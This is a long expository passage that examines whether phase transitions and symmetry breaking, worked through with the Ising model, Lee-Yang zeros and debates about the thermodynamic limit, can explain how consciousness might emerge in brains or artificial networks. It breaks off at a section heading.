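# Phase Transitions and the Physics of Emergence as a Model for Minds

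## What physicists mean by emergence and why it is applied to minds

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or behaviour that its parts do not have. Physicists mostly use the word for matter made of very many similar particles. A crystal is rigid although no atom in it is, and some metals conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, which a single electron cannot do. Many of these properties appear abruptly. Water at ordinary pressure stays liquid down to 0 °C and then freezes. A phase is a stable collective state of a large system, such as liquid or solid, and a phase transition is a change from one phase to another as temperature or some other condition varies. Physicists have worked out in mathematical detail how such transitions happen.

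Brains also consist of very many similar parts. As far as anyone knows, no single neuron sees red or feels pain, yet people do. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and writers on artificial intelligence therefore propose that consciousness appears in brains, or could appear in large artificial networks, somewhat as solidity appears in freezing water. The proposal is attractive because consciousness would then need nothing beyond matter and its organization. Whether physics supports the proposal depends on what the study of phase transitions has established, and on whether consciousness resembles the properties to which those findings apply.

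McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a long review of the subject across the sciences, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that a system has a property that its interacting parts lack individually. Water, for example, has a wetness that a single water molecule lacks. Graphite and diamond both consist of carbon atoms, but graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent because the atoms interact differently.

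The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), however, points out in *Varieties of Emergence* that file cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that none of their parts has, and nobody finds them mysterious. Such properties also need not appear suddenly. McKenzie reviews other characteristics associated with emergence, among them discontinuity, unpredictability and irreducibility, and reports that nobody has established whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for it. The pressure of a gas is a property of the molecules together, not of any single molecule, and it rises smoothly as more molecules are pumped in. A brain could likewise have properties that its neurons lack without ever having crossed a threshold.

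### Anderson on reduction and construction

The best-known statement of the physicists' view is *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), a short article in *Science* that grew out of a 1967 lecture. Philip Anderson, who worked on the theory of solids at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was annoyed by a talk he had heard at a meeting on "fundamental problems in condensed matter physics." A leader in materials science had said there were few or no such problems, since the fundamental laws were already known and only their application remained. Anderson replied that this treats two different claims as one.

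Anderson fully accepts reductionism, the claim that everything, including the workings of minds and bodies, obeys one set of fundamental laws. But he argues that this does not imply constructionism, the claim that someone who had those laws could start from them and reconstruct the rest of the world. He holds that constructionism is false because it breaks down when systems are large and complex. His clearest illustration is superconductivity, the resistance-free flow of current in certain cold materials. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it about 30 years before anyone did. They lacked the idea that a large system can settle into a state with less symmetry than the laws that govern it. Anderson leads up to this idea through a series of examples, from the ammonia molecule to the crystal.

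He then arranges the sciences in a hierarchy in which the elementary entities of each science obey the laws of the one below. Elementary particle physics is at the bottom, followed by many-body physics (the study of large collections of particles), chemistry, molecular biology and cell biology, and, higher still, physiology, psychology and the social sciences. He argues that each level requires new laws and concepts, and that finding them takes as much inspiration as it did at lower levels. "Psychology is not applied biology," he writes, "nor is biology applied chemistry." On his account, ordinary matter obeys simple electrodynamics and quantum theory at every level, and no new basic forces appear as things get bigger.

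Anderson calls the relation between a system and its parts "intellectually a one-way street". He argues that putting a system together from its laws is all but impossible, though taking it apart, in theory or in the laboratory, may be very fruitful. As an example, he cites what genetics gained from biochemistry.

Anderson's hierarchy of sciences includes psychology, but his article does not outline a theory of minds. After discussing crystals, he offers only a few guesses about other kinds of order that living things might involve: the regular but information-carrying structure of DNA, rhythms in time, and the specialization of functions. He describes part of this as piling speculation on speculation. He also warns that there may be "no useful parallel" between how complexity appears in the simplest cases of many-body physics and how it appears in truly complex biological and cultural systems,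 except that in both it is easier to analyse a system into its parts than to work out the system from them. He thought that more levels of organization lie between DNA and human behaviour than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics, and that each may need a whole new set of concepts.

Nineteen years later, Anderson did mention consciousness in a *Physics Today* column, *Is Complexity Physics?* (1991). He explains "emergent" as an old philosophical term for properties that do not already exist in the underlying material, and remarks that life and consciousness are emergent in this view. He gives no mechanism for either. He also worries that the new science of complexity might go the way of General Systems Theory, an earlier attempt at one framework for everything, and asks for specific, testable schemes that are not forced onto fields where they do not fit. The column therefore supports the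 claim that minds may need concepts of their own, but not the further claim that those concepts should come from condensed matter physics.

### Weak emergence, strong emergence and experience

Philosophers used the word "emergence" well before Anderson, and for a more radical idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the term to G. H. Lewes in 1875 and the fullest early theory to C. D. Broad. In 1925 Broad held that the characteristic properties of some wholes cannot be deduced, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of their parts outside such wholes. Enthusiasm for this view declined soon afterwards, when quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry began to connect levels that had looked separate. The revival of interest in emergence from the 1970s on owed much to work on complex systems, whose surprising behaviour does follow from simple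 rules. Both meanings have been in use since.

Emergence is weak when the new property follows in principle from the parts and their laws, however hard the derivation. A traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and someone who knew exactly how each driver brakes and accelerates could predict this. Chalmers uses the example of cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some of them produce moving patterns called gliders, which few people would guess from the rules but anyone can calculate from them. He defines weak emergence in terms of truths that are unexpected given the low-level principles. Defining it by derivability instead has the advantage that whether a property is weakly emergent does not depend on how clever the observer is.

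Emergence is strong when the new property does not follow, even in principle, from the parts and their laws. There is no agreed everyday example. The usual candidate is the way a colour looks. Chalmers argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, and that accounting for it would require new fundamental laws connecting physical states with conscious ones. He still finds it plausible that, in the actual world, duplicating someone's brain state would duplicate their conscious state. A law connecting the two could include a sharp threshold, so evidence that consciousness appears abruptly would not by itself show whether its emergence is strong.

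Anderson's examples from physics look like weak emergence by this standard, since theorists did eventually explain superconductivity. But he describes derivations that take the limit of infinitely many particles as "impossible", and how seriously to take that word depends on how we understand the limit.

Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is easier to illustrate than to define. Most of the literature uses the formula from Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?*, that an organism has conscious states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. John Searle's *Consciousness* (2000) gives everyday examples. Tasting beer is very different from hearing Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, and both differ from smelling a rose, but there is nothing it is like to be a car or a brick. Searle adds that some writers use "consciousness" for other things, such as awareness of oneself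 or any sufficiently complex intelligent behaviour. Those uses are legitimate, but a theory of how intelligent behaviour arises is not yet a theory of experience, and the two are easy to confuse when the subject is a machine that talks.

### Who has compared minds with phases of matter

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle calls consciousness emergent in the same "utterly harmless sense" as the solidity of ice (quoted in Robinson's *Searle and Subjectivity*, 2023). In a talk, *Our shared condition* (transcript on the subtitling site Amara), he says that a brain goes from conscious to unconscious much as water goes from liquid to solid. He relies on no theory of critical points, and he denies in the same talk that running the right program would be enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Gerhard Werner also adopted the physics in *Consciousness Viewed in the Framework of Brain Phase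 Space Dynamics* (2011), proposing that subjectivity is a level of reality that arises in phase transitions of the system of brain, body and environment.

Among recent preprints on language models, *Consciousness as a Jamming Phase* (Ouyang, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that consciousness is a jammed phase. Jamming happens when loose grains are packed tightly enough to lock into a solid. Ouyang treats a language model's internal representations of words as the grains. The amount of computation corresponds to temperature, the size of the model and its data to density, and the noise in training to stress. The proposal rests on analogy, with no new experiment. It also equates consciousness with generalized intelligence, so even if the physics held up, it would be an account of ability, which the paper calls consciousness.

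Some other preprints make claims about ability, not experience. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites Anderson to justify expecting abrupt reorganizations in large networks, and *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026) describes superintelligence as a dynamical phase transition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cautions that the jumps seen in neural networks differ in many ways from physical phase transitions. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) allows that consciousness could be emergent, in neurons or in silicon, but only if there is enough evidence that it results from well-defined critical phenomena. It also doubts that the origin of life fits the definition of a phase transition, although some physicists have claimed that it does.

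### The argument in steps

These authors differ a good deal, but an argument of the following shape lies behind most versions of the comparison.

1. Large collections of simple parts acquire new properties at thresholds. Symmetry breaking is the main physical account of how this happens. How sharp the thresholds can be depends on the thermodynamic limit, the mathematical limit of infinitely many parts, because real systems are finite.
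2. Brains and artificial networks are large collections of simple parts, with thresholds of their own. The evidence for this comes from the training of artificial networks, from anaesthesia and sleep, and from recordings of the waking brain. Universality, the identical behaviour of physically different systems near their critical points, bears on whether the difference between cells and silicon matters.
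3. Experience is the kind of property that such collections acquire. This is where the comparison with solidity comes in, since physicists can say why a lattice of molecules resists being pushed.
4. So experience may appear, in a brain or a network, at some threshold of size or organization. For a network on a digital computer there is a further difficulty, which is whether a running program is a collection of interacting parts in the physicist's sense or a calculation about one.

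Steps 1 and 2 could both be true and still imply nothing about experience. Large collections can acquire some new properties without acquiring a particular one. A heap of sand can have as many atoms as a magnet, but it never becomes magnetic. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3.

The mention of size in step 4 also needs care. *What is emergence, after all?* gives about 450 °C as the temperature above which a fridge magnet loses its magnetism. The magnet still has all its atoms, but the rise in temperature has taken it across a threshold. Having very many atoms makes the change look sharp, but adding more to the hot metal would not bring the magnetism back. Anyone who expects experience to begin in a network once it is big enough has to explain what in the network plays the role of temperature.

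## How a phase transition and symmetry breaking work

A fridge magnet loses its magnetism when it gets hot enough. Physicists can show why with the Ising model, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Each atom in the model has a spin, a tiny magnet that can point only up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point in the same direction than when they point in opposite directions. The only other thing the model can include is an outside magnetic field. Ernst Ising and his adviser Wilhelm Lenz invented it in the 1920s. As McKenzie recounts, physicists long thought it irrelevant to real magnets because it ignores the quantum mechanics of how atoms interact. They now use it as their standard example of a transition in which the behaviour of the whole can be traced from its parts.

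### From one spin to four

The energy of an arrangement of spins is

E = −J × (sum of s × s′ over all neighbouring pairs) − h × (sum of s over all spins)

where s and s′ are the values of two neighbouring spins, J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours and h is the strength of the outside field. A pair that agrees contributes −J and a pair that disagrees contributes +J. Left to itself at zero temperature, the magnet would settle into the arrangement with the least energy. At higher temperatures heat keeps reversing spins, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−E/kT), a rule that goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann. Here T is the temperature, k is a constant and kT is roughly the thermal energy available to each spin. Low-energy arrangements are always more probable, but the hotter the magnet, the smaller their advantage.

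The magnetization m is the average of all the spins. It is +1 when every spin points up and 0 when half point up and half point down. It is the order parameter, a measurable quantity of the whole system that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other.

Kadanoff's introduction to phase transitions, *More is the Same* (2009), starts with a single spin in a field. The spin's two states have probabilities proportional to e^H and e^−H, where H = h/kT is the strength of the field relative to the thermal energy. The average spin is therefore (e^H − e^−H)/(e^H + e^−H), or tanh(H). It equals 0.10 when H is 0.1, 0.76 when H is 1 and 0.96 when H is 2. The average changes smoothly with H, and with no field it is zero at any temperature, so a single spin has no phase transition.

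Four spins at the corners of a square form four neighbouring pairs and have 16 possible arrangements. Two of these, all up and all down, have energy −4J. Twelve have energy 0, and the two in which every spin opposes both its neighbours have energy +4J. The chance that all four spins are aligned is about 30% when kT is 4J and rises to about 90% when the square cools to kT = J. Coupling also makes the spins respond more strongly to a field. At the lower temperature, a field of H = 0.1 gives the square an average spin of 0.35, compared with 0.10 for a lone spin.

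But with no field the average is still exactly zero. Every arrangement has a mirror image, with all the spins reversed, that has the same energy and so the same probability. This is the model's symmetry, and it makes the average zero for any finite number of spins. Yet a fridge magnet has a finite number of spins, and it has a north pole.

### The mean-field equation

Listing arrangements soon becomes hopeless, since 100 spins have about 10³⁰ of them. Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss found a shortcut. Consider one spin with z neighbours. Its energy depends on the outside field plus J times the sum of its neighbours, which fluctuate all the time. Weiss replaced each neighbour by its average value, m. The spin then behaves like a lone spin in a field of strength h + zJm, and the result for one spin gives

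m = tanh((h + zJm)/kT)

With no outside field, and writing Tc for zJ/k, this becomes

m = tanh(m Tc/T)

The magnetization now appears on both sides of the equation because the aligned spins produce the field that aligns them. One way to solve it is to guess a small magnetization, calculate the right-hand side, and repeat with each new value until the result stops changing.

| T/Tc | First guess | Next three values | Final value |
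|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.091, 0.082, 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.111, 0.122, 0.135 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 | 0.96 |

For small numbers, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so each round multiplies the magnetization by about Tc/T. Above Tc the multiplier is less than one, and any stray alignment dies away. Below Tc it is greater than one, and the alignment grows until the flattening of the tanh curve stops it. Zero still solves the equation below Tc, but the slightest disturbance leads away from it. A negative first guess leads to −0.53 or −0.96, depending on the temperature, so the cold magnet has two equally good states, one positive and one negative. As the magnet cools below Tc, the magnetization grows continuously from zero, reaching about 0.05 at 0.999 Tc and 0.17 at 0.99 Tc.

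Averaging the neighbours is an approximation, and sometimes a bad one. For a single line of spins, each with two neighbours, the mean-field equation gives a transition at kT = 2J and a magnetization above 0.99 at a quarter of that temperature. In the exact calculation, about one neighbouring pair in 56 disagrees at that lower temperature. The spins beyond each such break can point the other way, so a long line has no overall magnetization. In two or three dimensions, as Kadanoff explains, many chains of neighbours connect any two distant spins, so the order survives local breaks. Lars Onsager solved the square lattice exactly in 1944 and found a transition at kT ≈ 2.27J, compared with 4J in the mean-field equation. McKenzie notes that many scientists had until then doubted that interactions between neighbours alone could produce long-range order.

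A billion spins in a line never order at any temperature above absolute zero, but the same spins in a sheet or a block can. To undergo such a transition, a brain or an artificial network would need both something that plays the role of temperature and the right pattern of connections between its parts.

### One valley becomes two

The same result can be pictured as a landscape whose height is the free energy at each magnetization. Spins in a cold magnet tend to align because alignment lowers their energy. Heat favours disorder because there are far more disordered arrangements. Among 100 spins, only one arrangement has all of them up, while about 10²⁹ have exactly half up. The free energy combines both effects as the energy minus the temperature times the entropy, which measures the number of arrangements on a logarithmic scale. The most probable magnetization has the lowest free energy.

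In the mean-field magnet, the energy per spin is −zJm²/2, as the Edinburgh lecture notes *Landau Theory of Phase Transitions* derive. Adding the entropy, and measuring from the value at m = 0, gives a free energy per spin, in units of kT, of

f(m) = −(Tc/2T) m² + ½(1 + m) ln(1 + m) + ½(1 − m) ln(1 − m)

The table gives its height at several magnetizations, positive or negative.

| T/Tc | m = 0 | m = ±0.25 | m = ±0.5 | m = ±0.75 | m = ±1 |
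|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.061 | 0.239 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.003 | −0.008 | 0.004 | 0.138 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.031 | −0.119 | −0.246 | −0.307 |

At 1.1 Tc the landscape is a single valley with its floor at m = 0. At 0.9 Tc there is a low ridge in the middle with a shallow valley on each side, and at 0.5 Tc the valleys are deep and far apart. The valley floors are at m = ±0.53 at 0.9 Tc and ±0.96 at 0.5 Tc, which are the nonzero solutions of the mean-field equation. For small m the formula is close to ½(1 − Tc/T)m² + m⁴/12. The first term changes sign at Tc, and this alone splits the valley in two.

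The landscape stays symmetric throughout, with its left half mirroring its right. But a magnet in the right-hand valley points in a direction that the energy formula doesn't single out. This is symmetry breaking, the idea physicists needed to explain superconductivity. The laws don't change, and a magnet pointing the other way would obey them just as well.

### Continuous and first-order transitions

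When a magnet cools through Tc with no outside field, its magnetization grows from zero without a jump. This is a continuous transition, and Tc is its critical point, where correlations extend across the whole system. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as the magnetization does when the outside field is reversed below Tc.

Suppose the magnet is at 0.9 Tc and points up. A weak downward field makes the "down" valley the lower one, but a ridge still separates the two valleys, so the magnet stays in the "up" valley. In the mean-field equation, that valley disappears only when the downward field reaches about 0.024 kT, and the magnetization then drops from 0.32 to −0.59. It jumps back up only when an upward field reaches the same strength. Between these two fields, the magnetization depends on the magnet's history, which is called hysteresis. At a downward field of 0.01 kT,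 for example, it is 0.48 if the magnet started up and −0.56 if it started down. In real magnets, a small region usually reverses early and spreads, so the jump happens at a weaker field than in the mean-field equation.

Boiling is a familiar first-order transition in which density jumps. It also takes latent heat, which changes the phase without raising the temperature. Boiling away a kilogram of water at 100 °C takes about 2,260 kilojoules, over five times as much as heating it from 0 °C to 100 °C. Freezing shows hysteresis. Very clean water can stay liquid many degrees below 0 °C until a first crystal forms, but ice at −5 °C does not melt until it warms to 0 °C.

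Liquid water can turn into vapour without any sudden change. In Kadanoff's diagram of water, the line of temperatures and pressures at which it boils ends at about 374 °C and 220 times atmospheric pressure. An experimenter can avoid crossing the line by raising the pressure, heating the water past that point and then lowering the pressure again. This complicates Kadanoff's argument that a phase transition must lie between any two regions where a material behaves in qualitatively different ways, as when people can walk on ice but not on water. A liquid cannot become a crystal without a phase transition, because the crystal's regular spacing breaks a symmetry that the liquid has, whereas liquid and vapour have the same symmetry. A sudden change along one route is therefore weak evidence that the two end states differ in kind.

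### Why large systems stay in one state

The mirror-image argument still holds, so over a long enough time a finite magnet spends as long pointing down as up. A fridge magnet keeps pointing one way because reversing would take so long. Anderson builds up to this point through a series of molecules.

Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. An upside-down pyramid has the same energy. The nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunnelling, which lets particles cross a barrier they lack the energy to climb, and this turns the pyramid inside out. Anderson puts the rate at about 3 × 10¹⁰ inversions a second. A state of ammonia that does not change in time must therefore be an equal mixture of both pyramids, and so has the full symmetry of the laws that govern it. According to Anderson, hydrogen phosphide, the same pyramid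 with a heavier phosphorus atom at the top, inverts ten times more slowly. No one has measured phosphorus trifluoride inverting. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, are left- or right-handed and never invert, either by tunnelling or by heat at normal temperatures.

His figure for hydrogen phosphide is badly wrong. Tunnelling splits a molecule's lowest energy level into two, and the gap between them gives the rate of inversion. For ammonia, *Tipping the scales* (2013) gives a gap of 0.8 cm⁻¹ (a unit of energy), or about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ inversions a second. For hydrogen phosphide, *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule* (Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko, 2016) gives a calculated gap of at most 10⁻¹⁰ cm⁻¹, or about three inversions a second. This is billions of times slower than ammonia, because hydrogen phosphide's barrier to inversion is wider and more than five times as high. Spectroscopists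 had by then looked for the splitting for more than 80 years without seeing it. The calculation also gives larger gaps when the molecule vibrates strongly, but a later experiment, *Search for Inversion Splitting of Phosphine*, found no splitting at a vibration where the predicted gap was twice the width of the spectral lines.

The correction sharpens Anderson's contrast but changes the lesson. Hydrogen phosphide has four atoms, like ammonia, but inverts more slowly because it has a higher barrier and heavier moving parts, so a system need not be large to get stuck in one arrangement. Anderson's claim that theory guarantees inversion of phosphorus trifluoride "in a reasonable time" also looks doubtful, because fluorine atoms are 19 times heavier than hydrogen atoms. Sugar has more atoms than ammonia, but it also differs in many other ways.

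The series illustrates what it means for a symmetry to break. A chemist who makes sugar from symmetrical ingredients gets as many left-handed molecules as right-handed ones, so the laws favour neither, but each molecule is stuck as one or the other. Anderson's next example is a crystal with a built-in electric direction. The opposite direction has the same energy, but the crystal would not reverse within the age of the universe.

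The Ising magnet shows the effect of size alone, because one can add spins and change nothing else. To reverse, the mean-field magnet has to cross the ridge at m = 0, which at 0.9 Tc is about 0.0082 kT per spin above the valley floors. This is tiny compared with the thermal energy of a single spin, but the whole magnet has to cross at once, so the total barrier is 0.0082 kT times the number of spins, N. The chance of being on the ridge instead of in a valley falls as e^(−0.0082N), and the time needed to reverse grows as e^(0.0082N).

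| Number of spins | Barrier, in units of kT | Reversal slower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | about 2 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | about 3,500 |
| 10,000 | 82 | about 3 × 10³⁵ |

If reversal would take a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds) without the barrier, a magnet of 1,000 spins would take a few nanoseconds to reverse, and one of 10,000 spins would take more than half a million times the age of the universe. Cooling also slows reversal. At 0.5 Tc the barrier is about 0.33 kT per spin, which slows the reversal of a 100-spin magnet by a factor of 10¹⁴.

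Mathematicians have proved that the time grows in this way. Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, studied a process that repeatedly picks a spin at random and resets it with the Boltzmann probabilities, given all the others. They asked how many steps it takes for the starting arrangement to stop mattering. Above Tc the number of steps grows only a little faster than N, and at Tc it grows as N^(3/2). Below Tc it grows exponentially, with an exponent exactly equal to the height of the free-energy ridge. For 10,000 spins, that is about 25 updates per spin at 1.1 Tc, on the order of 100 at Tc, and about 10³⁶ at 0.9 Tc. *Mixing Phases and Metastability for the Glauber Dynamics* (2024) credits the basic exponential result to Griffiths, Weng and Langer in 1966. The exponential slowdown is not limited to spins with two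 directions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Sharp mixing time asymptotics of Glauber dynamics for the Curie-Weiss-Potts model*, analysed the same slow crossing for spins that can take several values, where the cold system has several ordered states, each with one value dominant.

All these calculations assume that every spin interacts equally with every other. In an ordinary magnet, reversal can begin in one place and spread as a wall between "up" and "down" regions moves across the magnet. The barrier is the energy needed to form the wall, which grows with the wall's area rather than with the number of spins. This barrier is still enormous for any magnet big enough to hold. Even a cube of only a billion spins has 1,000 along each edge, so a wall across it cuts through a million neighbouring pairs.

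Size also explains how the magnet first comes to point one way. Kadanoff remarks that some small stray field is usually present. For 10²⁰ spins at 0.9 Tc, in a field so weak that a lone spin would average only 10⁻¹⁸, the two valleys differ in energy by about 100 kT. This makes one direction more than 10⁴⁰ times as probable as the other. Because so many spins are coupled, a field far too weak to detect in any one of them can decide the direction of the whole magnet.

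As the number of spins grows, the time for a reversal becomes longer than anyone could wait, but no particular number marks the point where the symmetry breaks. Whether a perfectly sharp transition needs infinitely many spins is a separate question.

### Rigidity and collective variables

In a large magnet well below Tc, the spins keep one another aligned. If someone forces one spin in an "up" magnet at 0.5 Tc to point down and then lets go, the field from its neighbours returns it to "up" with a probability of about 98%. Heat constantly reverses individual spins, but the direction of the magnet stays the same.

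Anderson's general term for this is rigidity. The parts of an ordered system have less energy when they keep certain fixed relations to one another, so an outside force moves the body as a whole. A crystal breaks the symmetry of space, which is the same everywhere and would allow the crystal to sit anywhere. Moving all the atoms together by the same distance therefore takes no energy, but moving one half of the crystal while the other stays put does. That is why pushing one end of an iron bar moves the other end. In *Emergence, Reduction, and Theoretical Principles*, Morrison (2006) points out that a crystal's rigidity and elasticity appear only when enough particles come together at a low enough temperature. Even then they may not appear, since helium at ordinary pressure stays liquid down to absolute zero.

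Order also makes a short description possible. Ten thousand spins have about 10³⁰¹⁰ arrangements. Ding and colleagues note that when the cold magnet is confined to a single valley, the process settles nearly as fast as it does above Tc. Only the crossing between valleys is slow. After a brief delay, the exact positions of the reversed spins no longer affect the magnet's behavior, and a physicist can describe it by its temperature, the outside field and m. Variables such as m, which describe the whole instead of any part, are collective variables.

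Physicists can calculate these variables from the parts. The free energy comes from the sum of e^(−E/kT) over all arrangements. As Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) explain in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, the rate at which the free energy changes with the field gives the magnetization. A second derivative gives how strongly the magnet responds to a change in the field. The calculation uses only the coupling J, the field, the temperature, the way the spins are connected and the Boltzmann rule, so the magnetization is weakly emergent by the definition used here.

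Morrison would resist that conclusion for real materials. She argues that emergent phenomena arise from their constituents but cannot be reduced to them or predicted from them. Nobody can solve the basic quantum equation accurately for more than about ten particles, and the approximations physicists use instead depend on experimental input. Yet some properties of superconductors are exact. She thinks these follow from symmetry breaking itself and would survive a large change in the microscopic theory. Their exactness does show that physicists can explain a superconductor without knowing every detail of its particles. But if many microscopic theories give the same result, it still follows from each of them, and by her own account physicists need a microscopic theory to explain how the symmetry breaks and at what temperature. The whole derivation exists for the Ising magnet on a square lattice.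 Onsager calculated its critical temperature from the couplings between neighbouring spins, without using measurements of any magnet.

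## Whether sharp transitions need infinitely many parts

Onsager's critical temperature is for a square lattice with infinitely many spins. Strictly, a phase transition is a point where the free energy is not smooth, and the free energy of any finite set of spins is smooth at every temperature above absolute zero. But real magnets, boiling water and brains all have finitely many parts. Some philosophers have concluded from this that no theory of the parts can fully explain a phase transition. If they are right, even a magnet has a property that does not follow from its atoms, and people who think the same of consciousness can cite magnets as a precedent.

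### Why a finite system changes smoothly

The sum of e^(−E/kT) over all arrangements is called the partition function, Z, and the free energy is F = −kT ln Z. For the square of four spins with no outside field,

Z = 2e^(4J/kT) + 12 + 2e^(−4J/kT)

where the three terms cover the square's 16 arrangements. Each term is a smooth function of temperature. "Smooth" here means what mathematicians call analytic: the curve has a slope, the slope has a slope, and so on without end, and all these values at one point fix the curve nearby. Adding finitely many such functions gives another one, and so does taking the logarithm, since Z is always positive. A hundred spins have about 10³⁰ terms instead of 16, but the argument is the same. It fails only for an infinite sum, which can have corners and jumps although none of its terms does.

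Menon and Callender explain why this is odd in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*. For a finite block of ice, warming past 0 °C is the same kind of change as warming past −13 °C, except that the thermodynamic quantities change much faster at 0 °C. Physicists took some time to accept that they needed the infinite limit. Butterfield and Bouatta recall that Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote at a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals.

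The argument assumes a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings. Menon and Callender report that in a completely isolated system with a fixed energy, the entropy can fail to be smooth even with finitely many particles. But the failure appears in higher derivatives as particles are added, at roughly the N/2-th derivative for N particles. With a thousand particles, an experimenter would have to detect a break in about the 500th derivative.

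### How Lee and Yang's zeros approach the real axis

In 1952 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang found a way to follow the smoothness as it gives out. Put the magnet in an outside field, and let x stand for e^(2H), where H is again the field relative to the thermal energy. An arrangement with n spins pointing up then contributes a term in xⁿ. Apart from a factor that is never zero, Z becomes a polynomial in x. For four spins at kT = J it is

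54.6 + 4x + 4.04x² + 4x³ + 54.6x⁴

The free energy is the logarithm of this, so it can be singular only where the polynomial is zero. In a real field, x and all the coefficients are positive, so the polynomial cannot be zero. Its four zeros lie elsewhere in the complex plane. Lee and Yang proved that all the zeros of an Ising magnet lie on the unit circle. Real fields correspond to the positive real axis, which crosses the circle at x = 1, where the field is zero.

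The free energy can develop a jump at x = 1 only if zeros come close to that point. For four spins, the nearest zeros are 85° away around the circle at kT = 4J and 47° away at kT = J. In a large magnet below its critical temperature, they are about 180°/(Nm) away, where N is the number of spins and m is the magnetization of one valley. At half the critical temperature, this angle is about 1.9° for 100 spins and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ degrees for 10²⁰ spins. The zeros reach the real axis only when N is infinite, and above the critical temperature they never do, because a gap around x = 1 remains however many spins there are.

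Butterfield and Bouatta explain the effect of the zeros by analogy with electricity. The free energy depends on x in the same way as an electrical potential depends on position when there is a charge at each zero. The magnetization is related to the slope of the free energy, as an electric field is to the slope of a potential. The field jumps across a continuous line of charge, but on a path between two separate charges it changes smoothly, over a distance comparable to the gap between them. In Lee and Yang's original model, a gas of hard particles that attract each other at short range, the zeros account in the same way for the jump in density when the gas condenses.

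A large cold magnet has only two likely states, so in a weak field it behaves like one giant spin, with an average magnetization of

m × tanh(NmH)

At 0.9 Tc, where m is 0.53, a mean-field magnet of 1,000 spins goes from −0.40 to +0.40 as the field rises from −0.0019 to +0.0019. With 10²⁰ spins, it does so between −2 × 10⁻²⁰ and +2 × 10⁻²⁰. (These are averages over times long enough for the magnet to reverse repeatedly. An actual magnet would stay stuck in one valley.)

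The formula also has what philosophers call a singular limit, a limit at which behaviour differs in kind from the behaviour at every stage on the way to it. If we set the field to zero and then add spins, the average stays zero, but if we first make N infinite in a weak upward field and then lower the field to zero, the average is 0.53.

### The puzzle of the boiling kettle

In 2001 Callender stated the difficulty as four claims that cannot all be true: a kettle contains finitely many molecules; the water in it boils; boiling is a singularity, a point where the free energy is not smooth; and statistical mechanics, which calculates the free energy by summing over arrangements of molecules, describes the kettle correctly. Since then, the debate has mostly been about which claim to give up or reinterpret.

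Kadanoff wrote that phase transitions are in some sense "products of the human imagination", a remark that Menon and Callender quote. He also wrote that they occur only in systems with infinitely many degrees of freedom. Norton, in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions*, calls this a memorable but extremely dangerous turn of phrase. Taken literally, it would mean that melting ice refutes the atomic theory of matter, since a piece of ice has finitely many atoms.

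Bangu (2009), in *Understanding Thermodynamic Singularities*, tries to find the source of the puzzle by distinguishing data from phenomena. Data are the readings an experimenter records, and a phenomenon is the stable pattern scientists infer from them. No finite set of readings can show a singularity, since a steep enough smooth curve will pass through the same points. The singularity must therefore belong to the description of the pattern, and the question is whether that description is true of the water or only convenient.

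### Batterman's argument for the infinite limit

In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (Batterman, 2004), a reply to Callender, the philosopher Robert Batterman rejects the idea that the thermodynamic limit leads physicists into error. He thinks thermodynamics is right to treat phase transitions as "real physical discontinuities" and to represent them by singularities. He compares them to a drop falling from a tap. The neck of water gets thinner until it breaks, and one body of water becomes two. Batterman considers this a real discontinuity too, and argues that physicists need an infinite idealization to understand it, which in this case means treating the water as a continuous fluid with no molecules.

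The statistical mechanics of finitely many molecules yields only smooth functions, which cannot describe a jump. If the density of water really jumps when it boils, that theory would leave out a real physical change. Menon and Callender classify this as ontological irreducibility and compare it to a dualist's view of the mind, on which neuroscience leaves out part of what exists.

Batterman's *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking* (2009) bases its case for the infinite limit more on explanation. Near their critical points, materials with very different microscopic make-up behave in the same way, and physicists explain this with the renormalization group. They repeatedly coarse-grain the description of a system, replacing each block of spins with a single spin, and look for a fixed point, a description that further coarse-graining leaves unchanged. They can repeat this forever only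 if the system is infinite. A cube of 10²³ spins has about 46 million along each edge, and merging blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 halves that number each time, so only a single block is left after about 25 rounds. Batterman concludes that physicists could not explain the shared behaviour without the infinite limit, even if they could calculate everything about each finite sample.

The argument therefore depends on three claims that can be judged separately: real transitions are discontinuous, a singular limit is a sign of emergence, and explaining shared behaviour requires treating finite things as infinite.

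### Whether real transitions are discontinuous

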